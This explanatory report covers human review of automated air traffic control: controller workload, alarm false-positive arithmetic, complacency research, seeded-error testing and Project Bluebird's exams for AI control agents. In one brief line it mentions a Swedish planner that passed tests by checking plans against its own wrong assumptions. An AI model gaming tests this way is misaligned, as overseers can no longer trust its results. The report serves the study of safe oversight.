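Workload was one of several causes. In its probable cause, the NTSB first cited the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach and the FAA's failure to act on earlier warnings. It also cited the air traffic system's overreliance on pilots to see and avoid one another, and the helicopter crew's failure to do so effectively. It then listed the high workload of the combined positions as an additional causal factor.

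### Limiting the traffic

The simplest way to reduce the load is to accept fewer aircraft. In the illustrative sector, cutting traffic from 90 aircraft an hour to 75 reduces the load of six items from 90 to 75 per cent, and the average wait from 54 to 18 seconds.

An hourly limit may not be enough. Reagan National had a limit of 67 scheduled flights an hour, but airlines grouped flights at the end of one hour and the start of the next, and Soper reports that operations sometimes reached a rate of 80 or more an hour. The NTSB recommended limits for each half-hour, like those at New York's LaGuardia. Reagan National's approach control centre had also never activated its software for spacing out arrivals, although it had had the software for at least ten years and controllers had trained on it.

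Limits delay airlines and passengers. Europe's en route delays in 2024 totalled 22.4 million minutes, the worst since 2001, and Luvini and colleagues attribute over half of that to limited control capacity and staffing. The prospect of delays can make limits hard to introduce. In 2023, staff at the approach control centre asked for a lower arrival rate. The centre's manager told investigators that the request went no further because it was "too political".

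### Splitting the work or adding a second person

If two controllers divide a 90 per cent load equally, each has a load of 45 per cent and the average wait falls from 54 seconds to about 5. Coordinating across the new boundary adds work, but even if it raises each controller's load to 55 per cent, the average wait is only about 7 seconds.

Splitting the combined position at Reagan National would have left one controller with seven aeroplanes and the other with five helicopters 90 seconds before the collision. The NTSB concluded that the tower should have separated the positions and that the helicopter crew might then have received an earlier and more effective warning. Some controllers preferred the combined position because they didn't have to coordinate with another controller and felt they understood the traffic better. Splitting an en route sector also leaves less room to turn aircraft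 away from one another, because each new sector is smaller.

Adding a second person to the same sector avoids the new boundary and lets two people share the queue of checks. The controller who gave a clearance is still the best person to check the record of it, because the second person may not remember it. The second person could check listed conflicts and levels agreed with other sectors.

A designer who counts on a second reviewer needs to give that person specific items to check and say which other tasks can wait, because both accidents show that having someone nearby is not enough. In Zurich, two assistants were in the control room around the time the technical work began, but nobody had trained them to monitor traffic. Assistants there also avoided judging how controllers worked, because some controllers regarded that as outside an assistant's role. At Reagan National, the assistant's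 duties included watching for conflicts, and the NTSB said she should have put that ahead of her notes when traffic rose.

Someone also has to decide when to bring in help. The Washington tower's procedures contained no guidance on when a controller should ask for relief, and its rule on the helicopter position had softened from "must be open" in 2016 to "should normally be decombined" by 2024. The NTSB recommended a risk assessment tool for supervisors, limits on how long supervisors work without a break, and a record of the reason whenever a tower combines positions. A review system could add a measurable trigger, such as splitting the sector when waits for urgent items have stayed above 30 seconds for several minutes, so that getting help doesn't depend on a busy person admitting they need it.

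These remedies need staff who may not be available. The FAA is thousands of certified controllers short of full staffing, according to an NPR report carried by WBOI. Before the Ueberlingen accident, Zurich had cut its night shift from three controllers to two because of a shortage. Afterward, the Swiss provider went back to three for the job that one man had been doing alone, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

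### Reviewing fewer items

Removing inspection points reduces the reviewer's load without adding staff. Going from six items per aircraft to four cuts the load from 90 to 60 per cent. But if 2 per cent of the removed items are wrong, between three and four errors an hour will go unreviewed.

Review on exception removes checks more selectively. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 items are wrong, and a filter selects 100 items for review, including 15 of the 20 wrong ones. With four items for each aircraft, the controller now has 36 items an hour to check instead of 360. Even if each takes 15 seconds because the selected items are harder, the load falls from 60 per cent to 15 per cent.

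If the controller catches 80 per cent of the errors among the selected items, 8 errors remain: 3 of the 15 selected and the 5 that the filter didn't select. Reviewing all 1,000 items would also leave 8 if the controller caught 60 per cent of the errors. The filter is therefore better if the controller would catch less than 60 per cent in a full review, which is plausible for a busy controller. The Vienna trials gave a rough minimum of 39 per cent.

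A filter can also select too many items. In this example, 85 of the 100 it selects turn out to be right. Similarly, the NTSB cites an estimate that 81 to 87 per cent of conflict alerts are nuisance alerts. In a study of 607 alerts, controllers did not respond to 44 per cent of those in terminal areas (the airspace around airports), and when they did act, they had usually done so before the alert. The NTSB warns that so many unnecessary alerts may lead controllers to respond poorly to critical ones.

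The number of items selected is a poor measure of how good the selection is. The readback monitor from Luvini and colleagues comes in two versions, and judging by the published scores, each raised 14 alarms in three hours of real traffic. At 20 seconds an alarm, checking them would take a controller less than 3 per cent of that time with either version. But the version with the larger language model missed one violation, while the faster version missed four.

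### Errors that the software is sure about

The five errors the filter missed are the most troublesome part of the example. Filters often rely on a confidence score, which is the software's estimate of how likely it is to be right. If the speech recogniser transcribes "three seven zero" as "three four zero" with 99 per cent confidence, the filter passes the wrong level without review. The controller has no reason to look for the error, because the filter is meant to spare them from checking the items it passes.

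Accurate confidence scores would not solve this. If the software is right exactly 99 per cent of the time when it reports 99 per cent confidence, 1 in 100 of those items is still wrong. The designer can use the scores to estimate how many errors to expect, but not to identify which items contain them. Scores can also become less accurate when conditions change, for example when a new airline has a callsign that sounds like a familiar one.

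Selecting items by risk can fail in a similar way. Suppose the filter shows the controller only clearances that affect a predicted conflict. Once the system has wrongly recorded 340 for Northair 52, it fails to predict the conflict with Coastline 318, so the filter doesn't show the controller the error.

A filter therefore also needs evidence from outside the component. Comparing the record with the level Northair 52's crew have selected can reveal the error, however confident the recogniser was. The software can also recalculate the path with similar-sounding values, even ones the recogniser rated unlikely, and ask for confirmation if any of them produces a conflict. Both methods select more items for review, but the controller can see at once why each was selected.

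The designer also needs to know how many errors remain among the items not selected for review. Other staff can check a random sample of these items from the log, without using the controller's time. The sample has to be large. If they check 300 items and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, by a standard statistical rule that divides 3 by the sample size. In the illustrative sector, with 324 unselected items an hour, that would be about three undetected errors an hour. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1 per cent requires checking about 3,000 items without finding an error.

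### Automation that adapts to workload

Adaptive automation takes over more of the work when the person is busy and hands it back when the load falls. In busy periods, a review system could show four items for each aircraft instead of six, or raise the threshold for selecting an item.

Aricò, Borghini and colleagues tested a version of this in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (2016), with twelve student controllers in a realistic simulator in Toulouse. Sensors measured the students' brain activity, and the system switched on extra support when the signals indicated high workload. This happened mostly in the demanding parts of the scenarios, and the students' measured workload fell. The study shows that the trigger can work in a simulator, but not that it would help experienced controllers catch more of a system's errors.

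A control room could start with a simpler trigger, such as the number of waiting items and how long the oldest has waited. These figures are already in the software and need no sensors. The support should switch on at a higher load than it switches off, perhaps 80 and 60 per cent, so that the display doesn't change back and forth every minute.

Reducing the checks also reduces oversight at the busiest time. The queue gets shorter because the system shows the reviewer fewer items, but the errors in the hidden items remain. It would be safer to bring in a second person or hold back traffic first, and to use adaptive review for the minutes until that takes effect.

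Controllers also have to know what has changed. At Überlingen, the controller did not know that the visual conflict alert was off. An adaptive system could recreate that problem several times a shift if it silently stopped showing recorded levels for review. The display should list the checks that are off. When the load falls, the software should bring back any skipped items that still affect an aircraft in the sector.

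## Why reviewers miss errors in a system that is usually right

A controller can accept a wrong proposal even with enough time to check every one. Suppose the software proposes 20 clearances an hour and one in 500 is wrong. The controller then sees a wrong one about once every 25 hours of work, after hundreds of correct ones. Research on controllers, pilots and other operators offers several explanations for why controllers miss the wrong one.

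### Why checking declines

People attend to what seems urgent, and answering a pilot's call seems more urgent than checking a proposal from software that has been right all week. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found automation complacency when people had several tasks at once and the manual tasks competed with the automated one for their attention. Both experts and novices showed it, and practice alone did not remove it. The review treats automation bias as a closely related problem that also depends on attention.

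Reviewers are also more likely to miss errors when they don't expect any. In visual search tasks, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, partly because they stop searching sooner. A controller who has found nothing wrong in hundreds of proposals has good reason to expect the next one to be fine, and a quick look will seem to confirm it.

The first error after a long run of good advice is therefore especially hard to catch. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compared first failures in which the software gave wrong advice with those in which it gave none. Wrong advice reduced people's accuracy much more. A controller who knows about a conflict may likewise do better with no proposal than with a bad one. But if the software has also left the conflict off the list, the controller may not know it exists.

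Watching for rare events is tiring, and people often begin to miss more of them within the first half hour. Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024), in *Ironies of Generative AI*, note that monitoring can be a lot of work even when the person appears to be doing little. When airliners gained automation that detects nearby traffic, pilots reported spending more time trying to understand the automation and less time flying.

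A reviewer also knows less about a plan than the person who made it. A controller who decides to stop Northair 52 at flight level 340 has already thought about the traffic at that level and the agreement with the next sector. A controller who receives "340" from the software has only the number, and has to reconstruct the reasoning to check whether the number is wrong.

Programmers who use AI assistants have also reported that errors are harder to spot in code they did not write. When many suggestions appeared at once, some just scanned for familiar keywords. In one comparison that Simkute and colleagues cite, people using the assistant Copilot failed to finish their tasks more often than people using ordinary autocomplete, and were no faster when they did finish. A controller has only minutes to find a fault, much less than the hour a programmer can spend.

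### Experiments with controllers as monitors

In 2001 Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman measured what happens when air traffic controllers only monitor traffic instead of controlling it. They were studying Free Flight, a plan to let pilots choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft. The figures below come from *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, a set of research notes on the experiment. Accounts differ on whether 14 or 18 controllers took part.

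Each controller worked both as an active controller and as a monitor, with an average of 11 aircraft in moderate traffic and 17 in heavy traffic. The researchers used the same traffic patterns in both roles but rotated the routes and callsigns, so that differences in performance would not come from easier conflicts. Active controllers had to detect potential conflicts and resolve them with clearances, while monitors only had to click a button when they detected one.

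On average, active controllers detected a potential conflict 251 seconds ahead and monitors 197 seconds ahead. Monitoring caused no delay in moderate traffic, but in heavy traffic monitors took 118 seconds longer. That is more than half of the three and a half minutes available for computation and review in the earlier time budget.

However, monitors did not miss significantly more conflicts. Traffic volume mattered much more. Controllers missed 15 per cent of potential conflicts in moderate traffic and 65 per cent in heavy traffic, though the 65 per cent may partly reflect the unfamiliar airspace, which lacked the usual route structure. Monitors also remembered fewer altitudes correctly (6 per cent compared with 17 per cent), but this difference was only marginally significant.

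These controllers were monitoring pilots who kept their own aircraft separated, not software that did it for them. Metzger and Parasuraman regarded the two as equivalent because the controller loses the authority to decide in both cases. That is plausible, but controllers may trust pilots and software to different degrees, and the experiment did not test this.

An FAA experiment supports this. In *Implications of reduced involvement in en route air traffic control* (Willems and Truitt, 1999), controllers worked four 30-minute scenarios, some as active controllers and some as monitors. They knew less about the traffic when monitoring, and less still when the task load rose, but they did not feel that their awareness had changed. This suggests that a supervisor can't find out whether a controller has lost track of the traffic just by asking.

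In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) ran two experiments with experienced controllers in simulated Free Flight to study what happens when a conflict aid fails. A reliable aid improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. When the aid was inaccurate, controllers detected one particular conflict better manually than with the aid.

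Simkute and colleagues take this to mean that controllers were better at detecting conflicts without the unreliable automation. The result is narrower than that, because an aid can make people worse at catching its failures and still help them overall. Suppose a controller alone detects 80 per cent of conflicts, and with the aid detects 95 per cent of those it finds but only 40 per cent of those it misses. If the aid finds 98 per cent of conflicts, then in every 1,000:

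| | Controller alone | Controller with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected among the 980 the aid finds | 196 | 49 |
| Undetected among the 20 the aid misses | 4 | 12 |
| Total undetected | 200 | 61 |

The aid is clearly worth having in this invented case, and would be as long as it found more than about 73 per cent of conflicts. But the controller misses three times as many of the 20 conflicts that only a person could catch as they would without the aid. An organisation that relies on controllers to cover the aid's failures therefore has to measure how well they detect those failures while using it, because their detection rate without the aid would be too optimistic.

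In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Onnasch and colleagues looked for such a trade-off across 18 experiments. More automation went with better routine performance and, less clearly, with lower workload, but also with worse performance when the automation failed and poorer situation awareness. The harm seemed most likely when automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. In the example chain, that step lies between the list of conflicts and the resolution proposal. The line is probably not sharp, since de Rooij and colleagues cite research in which handing over detection alone led controllers to choose inferior solutions.

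Trials with learned systems have so far added little on this point. MAHALO's report, for example, describes no deliberately unsafe proposals.

### Too much work and too little

Overload and complacency can reinforce each other. A busy controller accepts proposals without checking them, and usually nothing goes wrong. If one proposal in 500 is wrong, 20 unchecked proposals have a 96 per cent chance of all being correct. At 40 seconds a check, the controller has saved 13 minutes and seen no sign that skipping the checks was a bad idea. After several such hours, skipping them can become a habit that continues when traffic is light.

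When a wrong proposal gets through, the work of recovering from it leaves the controller even less time to check the next one, which Simkute and colleagues call a vicious cycle. In a spacecraft simulator study they cite, operators missed failures because they complied with recommendations without assessing them properly.

Reducing the workload helps only up to a point, because people also monitor badly when they have too little to do. The National Academies' *Flight to the Future* (1997) therefore treats a controller's workload as a continuum from low to high and examines it together with vigilance. It also notes that no single pattern fits all controllers, because the work differs between towers, approach units and en route centres.

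Eurocontrol gives night traffic as an example of when ARGOS might act autonomously. Light traffic with simple conflicts is a sensible place to start, but it also means the controller watches for hours with little to do, at a time when people are sleepy. The monitoring experiments are a poor guide to such a shift because Willems and Truitt's scenarios lasted only half an hour each, and the delay in the 2001 experiment appeared only in heavy traffic.

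### An alarm for rare errors

Designers might respond by adding a second program that checks each proposal and sounds an alarm when it finds a likely error. Suppose the alarm catches 90 per cent of wrong proposals and sounds falsely on 5 per cent of correct ones. These rates are illustrative. The share of alarms that are right is:

(0.002 × 0.90) ÷ (0.002 × 0.90 + 0.998 × 0.05) ≈ 0.035

About 3.5 per cent of the alarms are right, or one in 29. The counts for 10,000 proposals make the reason easier to see:

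| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Correct proposals | 499 | 9,481 | 9,980 |
| Total | 517 | 9,483 | 10,000 |

The alarm wrongly flags only a small percentage of correct proposals, but there are so many correct proposals that these false alarms far outnumber the errors. Even if the alarm caught every wrong proposal, fewer than 4 per cent of its alarms would point to a real error.

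At 20 proposals an hour, the controller hears an alarm about once an hour, but a correct one only about once in 28 hours. After a few shifts, it is natural to dismiss the alarms. If the controller investigates only half of them, the controller and the alarm together catch 9 of the 20 wrong proposals, although the supplier can truthfully advertise a 90 per cent detection rate. The controller may also stop checking proposals that raise no alarm, understandably, since only about one in 4,700 of those is wrong.

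Ignoring the alarm would still be a mistake, because a proposal that triggers it is 17 times as likely to be wrong as an average one. At 40 seconds a check, investigating all 517 alarms takes 5.7 hours and finds 18 errors, or one every 19 minutes. Checking every proposal without the alarm takes more than 5.5 hours per error found, even if the controller recognises every one. But the controller experiences mostly false alarms, 499 out of 517.

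Making the alarm less sensitive means it misses more errors. If it sounded on 1 per cent of correct proposals and 70 per cent of wrong ones, it would miss 6 errors instead of 2, and only about 12 per cent of its alarms would be right. To catch 90 per cent of errors with half its alarms right, it could sound on only about one in 550 correct proposals.

The 90 per cent figure is probably too high if the alarm uses the same inputs as the software that made the proposal, because a wrong cleared level can cause errors in both. False alarms may also cluster in certain places, such as where two busy routes cross. A controller who has seen only false alarms there may miss a real one.

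Weak alarms also make it hard to decide when to act. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, taught controllers, pilots and dispatchers the rules of a future system in which controllers would step in only for exceptions, then studied how they handled situations that system might produce. If controllers intervene early, they have little evidence to justify the disruption, but waiting for better evidence leaves them little time to resolve the problem. The reviewer's best option is a quick check, so the alarm should show which value looks wrong and what contradicts it.

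### False alerts in real operations

Human-factors researchers distinguish between compliance, which is acting when an alert sounds, and reliance, which is assuming that all is well when no alert sounds. False alerts mainly reduce compliance, and missed events mainly reduce reliance. NLR's *Changing approaches to ATM warning and alert systems* lists two dangers of software that warns when an aircraft departs from its clearance: the controller may ignore a true alert, or may come to depend on the software and overlook a deviation when there is no alert.

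Evidence from real control rooms is more reassuring than the arithmetic. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed the radar tracks around 495 conflict alerts in en route airspace to look for a "cry wolf" effect, in which false alerts lead people to ignore true ones or respond late. Forty-five per cent of the alerts were false, with a range from 28 to 58 per cent.

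Centres with more false alerts had more alerts without a response, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers there ignored true alerts or responded to them later. Controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded. A conference paper by the same team, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, also found no link between a centre's false-alert rate and losses of separation.

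The likely explanation is that these controllers were watching the traffic anyway and had often seen the problem first. When a conflict was hard to picture, they depended more on the alert system but were less inclined to act on its alerts. A reviewer of proposed clearances may often be in that position. More than half of the alerts in the study were true, so its result can't be applied to an alarm that is right 3.5 per cent of the time.

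Some real alerts are even less accurate. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 short-term conflict alerts from 11 months in West African upper airspace. Experts classified all but two as false. Controllers there also had other tools for anticipating conflicts, including warnings about aircraft leaving their route or cleared level. The paper warns that controllers may start to disregard alerts if the false ones sound the same as other alarms. This concern is reasonable, but the paper did not measure the effect.

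*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) describes research on a system that takes over a fighter aircraft to stop it hitting the ground. One pilot thought pilots would probably switch it off after a single mistake. Its designers therefore made it act only after a human pilot would have, which avoids most nuisance activations. The system has since been credited with saving 13 pilots. An alarm for controllers can't wait as long, because the controller still has to understand the problem, speak to the crew and hear the readback.

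### When checking less is reasonable

Some researchers object to the word "complacency" because it can blame a person for a sensible division of attention. If a controller has time to check only one proposal in four and picks them at random, about three-quarters of the wrong ones will go unchecked. That may still be the best use of the controller's time if the rest of the sector needs more attention. To show complacency, an investigator who finds that the controller did not check the fatal proposal would also need evidence that the controller checked less than a competent colleague would have with the same workload and experience of the software.

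Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* distinguishes misuse, in which operators rely too much on automation, from abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without enough regard for its effect on people. If an organisation installs software that produces more proposals than a controller can check, a missed error is at least partly the result of abuse.

Gaube and colleagues, drawing on Rieger and colleagues (2025), write that successful error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, whether the overseer can identify them, and how well the available interventions work. A more careful controller could improve only some of these factors.

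The objection is a good one when assigning blame. It does not make the aircraft any safer, but it does affect the choice of remedy. A controller who already divides their time sensibly cannot check more just because a manager asks, so the organisation has to provide more staff or select fewer items for review.

### Ways to keep reviewers checking

Warning controllers that the software can fail is unlikely to be enough. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Letting trainees experience a few failures looks more promising. In laboratory simulations of process control, people trained this way later checked the software's advice more thoroughly, though the training did not eliminate the problem.

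The effect may fade after months of correct proposals, and controllers who practise on obvious faults may not recognise subtle ones. Trainers should use errors the system could really make, such as an assumed climb rate that is too high. They also need to show how rare these errors are. Hobbs and Li note that people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, then quickly lose trust after any mistake.

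A more demanding approach is to hide each proposal until the controller has entered their own solution. The controller should then have a picture of the conflict and an answer to compare with the software's. Experienced controllers in ARTIMATION already made this comparison, but the trial did not measure whether it helped them catch bad solutions.

A controller might save no time by solving every conflict before seeing the software's solution. The controller could instead choose only whether to turn the aircraft or change its level or speed. At 5 seconds each, 20 such choices an hour would take 100 seconds, and the controller could look more closely when the software chose differently. Agreement would still be weak evidence that the solution was right if the controller and the software had both relied on the same wrong level.

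Organisations could also seed live work with known errors. Airport security does this by adding fictional weapons to X-ray images of real bags and telling the screener afterwards. If one proposal in 100 were a seeded error, the controller would meet one about every five hours, in addition to the real error every 25 hours. Errors would seem less rare, and the organisation could measure how many of the seeded ones the controller caught.

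Seeded errors are riskier in air traffic control than in baggage screening because aircraft keep moving while someone explains the test. If the controller accepts a seeded error, the software has to block the resulting clearance before it reaches the crew. That is feasible when clearances go by data link and much harder when the controller speaks them. Seeded errors also use up checking time, and a controller who suspects a test may be slow to act on a real error. A simulator or a recording of real traffic is therefore a better place to start.

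Wickens, Clegg and colleagues recommend that software show when it is less certain, so that people follow weak advice less readily than strong advice. A related idea is likelihood alerting, in which an alarm has several levels instead of being only on or off. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a paper on cockpit traffic alerts, calls for more research on this approach's benefits.

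Errors can remain rare even among the proposals that the software marks as uncertain. Suppose it marks 1,000 of 10,000 proposals, and these include 12 of the 20 wrong ones. The mark is useful, but 98.8 per cent of the marked proposals are still right, so the controller may learn to ignore it. The other 8 errors are unmarked and will probably get less attention than they would if the software marked nothing.

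Another option is to return some of the traffic to manual control for part of each shift. The 2001 experiment supports this indirectly, because active controllers detected conflicts earlier in heavy traffic. Dividing the traffic by flight, as de Rooij proposes, would have a similar effect without switching the whole sector back and forth. But each handover is risky, because the controller has to learn what the aircraft are doing. Supervisors will also prefer to schedule manual periods when traffic is light, although the benefit in the experiment appeared when it was heavy.

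Manual control also helps controllers keep their skills. They learn to judge proposals largely by solving similar conflicts themselves. If software handles 90 per cent of conflicts, a controller needs ten years to get the practice that one year used to provide. The remaining conflicts are also likely to be the hardest, because software usually takes over the simple ones first. New controllers would be worst off, since they would lose the easy cases they learn from.

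Regular simulator sessions without the software can replace some of this practice, but they take controllers away from centres that may already be short of staff. They also test skill better than vigilance, because everyone in the session knows the software is off. Managers can still use the results to set a limit on traffic. If most controllers can safely handle 12 aircraft by hand, controllers in a sector that routinely holds 18 cannot safely switch the software off.

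## Testing the controller and the system together

Engineers test the software by giving it traffic and counting its mistakes. To test the oversight as well, they have to present those mistakes to a controller and count how many would still affect an aircraft. Otherwise, a supplier can show that its conflict detector finds 98 per cent of conflicts without anyone knowing whether a controller would catch the other 2 per cent.

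Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding forms of oversight. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person notices a bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person relies on good outputs and corrects bad ones, so that the two together do better than either alone. A controller who takes over smoothly when the screen goes blank may still accept a wrong flight level while the screen is working, so a test has to cover both handover and error detection.

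### Four stages of testing

The conditions in this table are one reasonable set, not an official standard.

| Stage | What happens | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The chain processes recorded traffic and radio calls | Error rates, including at peak traffic and with data missing, are no higher than the designer assumed |
| Simulation with controllers | Controllers review the output while handling simulated traffic | They miss fewer dangerous errors than a set limit and can take over by hand |
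| Running alongside live operations | The chain processes live data, but its output affects no aircraft | Error rates match those from replay in all common weather and traffic |
| Limited use | Controllers use the output in one sector, with a cap on traffic | The in-service measures stay within their limits for the whole planned period |

Replay costs little to run and can cover months of traffic, but the recorded aircraft followed the real controller's clearances. If that controller turned Northair 52 and the software would have stopped its climb instead, the recording cannot show what would have happened had the climb been stopped. Replay is therefore a better test of the software's transcripts, predicted paths and lists of conflicts than of its proposals.

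Running the software alongside live operations has the same limitation, since the controller will often resolve a conflict before the software's proposal matters. It does show how the software handles late data and unusual weather. A second controller could review the output at a separate desk, but would have no pilots to answer and would know that no aircraft depends on the result.

Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) write in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* that Project Bluebird aims to run the world's first live trial of this kind on a sector of airspace. Aerospace America reported that trials on historic flight records would lead up to live trials in 2026. The results the project published in January 2026 come from simulation.

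Even limited use exposes real passengers to the system. KUNR reported that when the FAA chose three Washington-area airports for the launch of SMART, Representative Don Beyer, whose district includes one of them, objected to his constituents being used as "guinea pigs". A quiet sector is still the right place to start. But success there is weak evidence of performance in peak traffic, so the organisation should relax one restriction at a time.

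It should also write down each condition before the stage begins. Otherwise it may end up like the FAA, whose administrator named no benchmarks when asked what had justified expanding SMART early. If engineers change the software, the new version should go back to replay.

### An exam for trainee controllers, taken by software

Project Bluebird's test framework, Machine Basic Training, adapts the five-month course that NATS gives all its new trainees. Students control traffic in about 30 simulator exercises, set in an invented sector called Medway. Instructors grade them on safety, controlling, planning, coordination with other sectors, communication and human factors, which includes resilience after mistakes.

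In 15 workshops with controllers and instructors, Carvell and colleagues worked out which parts of the course could apply to software. They kept the first four competencies and left out communication and human factors. An AI agent can practise on the training exercises as often as its developers like, but the exam exercises stay hidden.

The exam consists of three 30-minute runs. An instructor watches each one, writes a report and grades each competency on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A separate assessor then reads the reports and rates each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. No single competency has a fixed pass mark, but a candidate must be rated satisfactory in all of them to pass.

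Two agents have taken the exam. Hawk follows a decision tree based on interviews with experts. Falcon represents each aircraft's path as a series of waypoints and levels, which an optimisation program adjusts until it finds a safe and efficient plan.

| Agent and exam | Good enough in | Not good enough in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
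| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Both agents failed on safety without a loss of separation, so a test that counted only such losses would have given both a perfect score. The assessor found that Falcon had not *ensured* separation in several situations, meaning the aircraft would have stayed apart only if nothing unexpected happened. The assessor noted one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation in Hawk's runs.

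The written reports also helped the developers. After the first exam, the assessor criticised Hawk for short-term plans and missed exit levels. The developers changed its logic to find conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, and in August every aircraft left the sector at its agreed level.

Hawk's second result fell short on one competency, safety. The project's researchers describe the result as close to a pass, which is true only by the number of competencies met.

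In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by the air traffic control trade body CANSO, Richard Cannon of NATS said the team had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up with the exam. The agent then struggled with long-term planning, which Cannon blamed on processing power rather than the agent's method. More computing power may improve its plans, but wouldn't necessarily make it leave a safe margin in case a pilot responds late. His account also shows why software should be tested at the speed and traffic level it will handle in use.

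To check whether instructors grade consistently, the researchers had at least seven instructors score each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means they put the runs in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The researchers call this strong agreement, but two instructors could still disagree about a run, which is a good reason to use several. Instructors were at least as consistent when grading agents as when grading trainees.

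The framework doesn't test whether a human reviewer would catch the agent's errors. The instructor in an exam is looking for faults and has no aircraft to handle. If the seven faults in Hawk's runs came from one set of three runs, there was about one every 13 minutes, and a controller on duty might have missed several of them. Experts have already judged these clearances to be wrong, so testers could show them to working controllers and see whether they catch the errors.

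### The BluebirdDT simulator

The exams run on BluebirdDT, which also reproduces the 32 sectors of the London Area Control Centre. BluebirdDT draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016 (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026, *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*).

A user chooses one or more sectors to simulate, and aircraft elsewhere follow their recorded paths. When an aircraft enters a chosen sector, the simulator takes over its motion so that the aircraft can respond to new clearances. This avoids the main limitation of replay, but the results depend on how realistically the simulated aircraft fly.

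A learned model varies each aircraft's speed and rates of climb and descent, because two aircraft of the same type rarely fly identically. In a week of recorded descents by Boeing 737-800s, the model's most likely prediction was wrong by an average of 566 feet a minute, compared with 1,009 for a standard industry model. Even so, an error of 566 feet a minute sustained for one minute would use up more than half the vertical separation minimum.

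The simulator gives agents a wind forecast but hides the actual wind, and its simulated pilots can respond late or misunderstand a clearance. This makes it harder for an agent to pass by testing its plans against its own wrong assumptions, as the Swedish planner did.

Controllers can watch an agent at work, take over individual aircraft, replay a run and see the agent's planned manoeuvres if it supplies them, which is much of what a test of reviewers needs. But Machine Basic Training replaces radio with text and allows several instructions to be sent at once, so a controller would not have to wait for a free frequency or listen to a readback. Testing the full chain would need radio audio, as in the AIRHILT simulator from Garib and colleagues. Other groups could build on *BluebirdATC*, Project Bluebird's open-source version.

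### The assurance case for a learning agent

An assurance case is an argument that divides a claim about a system into smaller claims and links each one to evidence. Keane and colleagues are writing one to show that BluebirdDT is realistic enough for its intended uses. They have listed the evidence they need but do not yet claim to have enough of it.

A second case is an agent that Project Bluebird trained by reinforcement learning. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) let the agent choose among five small actions and combined each burst of actions into a single clearance. In experiments on steering aircraft horizontally, the agent performed about as well as one trained with 37 actions.

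*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, an undated case study, imagines this agent in a live trial in one London sector. The agent proposes clearances, and a controller accepts, changes or rejects them and speaks to the pilots. The main claim is that controllers, engineers and regulators can each understand the agent's behaviour well enough to do their part. The case study suggests four lines of argument:

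- Engineers analyse what the training rewards taught the agent to put first, such as separation or staying on route.
- Simulations show that explanations help controllers without overloading them.
- Monitoring software detects when the agent is outside the conditions it has been tested in, and prompts closer oversight or a return to manual control.
- The organisation decides who keeps records, who reviews the trial and when it should end.

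In the scenario, the agent has already passed Machine Basic Training. This premise is invented, since the published exams covered only Hawk and Falcon, and neither passed. The case study outlines the evidence someone would need to collect and contains no results.

The case study proposes monitoring, as one signal, the agent's own estimate of its future reward, which may drop suddenly when the traffic situation gets worse. It warns that nobody has yet established how this estimate relates to safety. The estimate could also stay high during a dangerous error, because an agent that has the wrong cleared level for an aircraft would use that level in its estimate too.

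The suggested evidence on controllers includes their workload and response times with and without explanations. These are worth measuring, but a controller can accept a wrong proposal quickly and with little effort. To find out whether the oversight works, testers need to know which proposals are wrong.

### Designing a test of the reviewer

The test needs seeded errors at every inspection point:

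| Inspection point | Seeded error | The controller catches it by |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded clearance | 310 instead of 330, or the right level on the wrong aircraft | Correcting the record |
| Expected path | A climb rate the aircraft cannot reach | Correcting the path or allowing more room |
| List of conflicts | A real conflict left out | Separating the two aircraft anyway |
| Resolution proposal | A level that another aircraft already occupies | Rejecting or changing the proposal |

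Testers should put the error into the intermediate output and let the later components use it. If they changed only the number on the screen, the predicted path would not match it, and the mismatch would give the controller a clue that a real error would not.

Testers should also set a deadline for each error, the last moment at which a new clearance could still keep the aircraft apart. In the Harbour 61 example, a controller who noticed the wrong level after three minutes had only 20 seconds left to stop the climb. Testers should record such late catches separately, because the controller found the error but may not have prevented the harm.

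The sessions should include normal traffic, peak traffic and long quiet periods. A quiet session should last at least two hours, with an error near the end, because Willems and Truitt's monitoring scenarios lasted only 30 minutes each.

In other sessions, testers should make the software fail. An obvious failure, such as a blank screen, tests whether the controller can take over. A silent failure, such as a conflict list that stops updating, also tests whether the controller notices. The controller at Überlingen did not notice a failure of this kind. Testers should measure the time until the controller notices and the time until every aircraft is under manual control.

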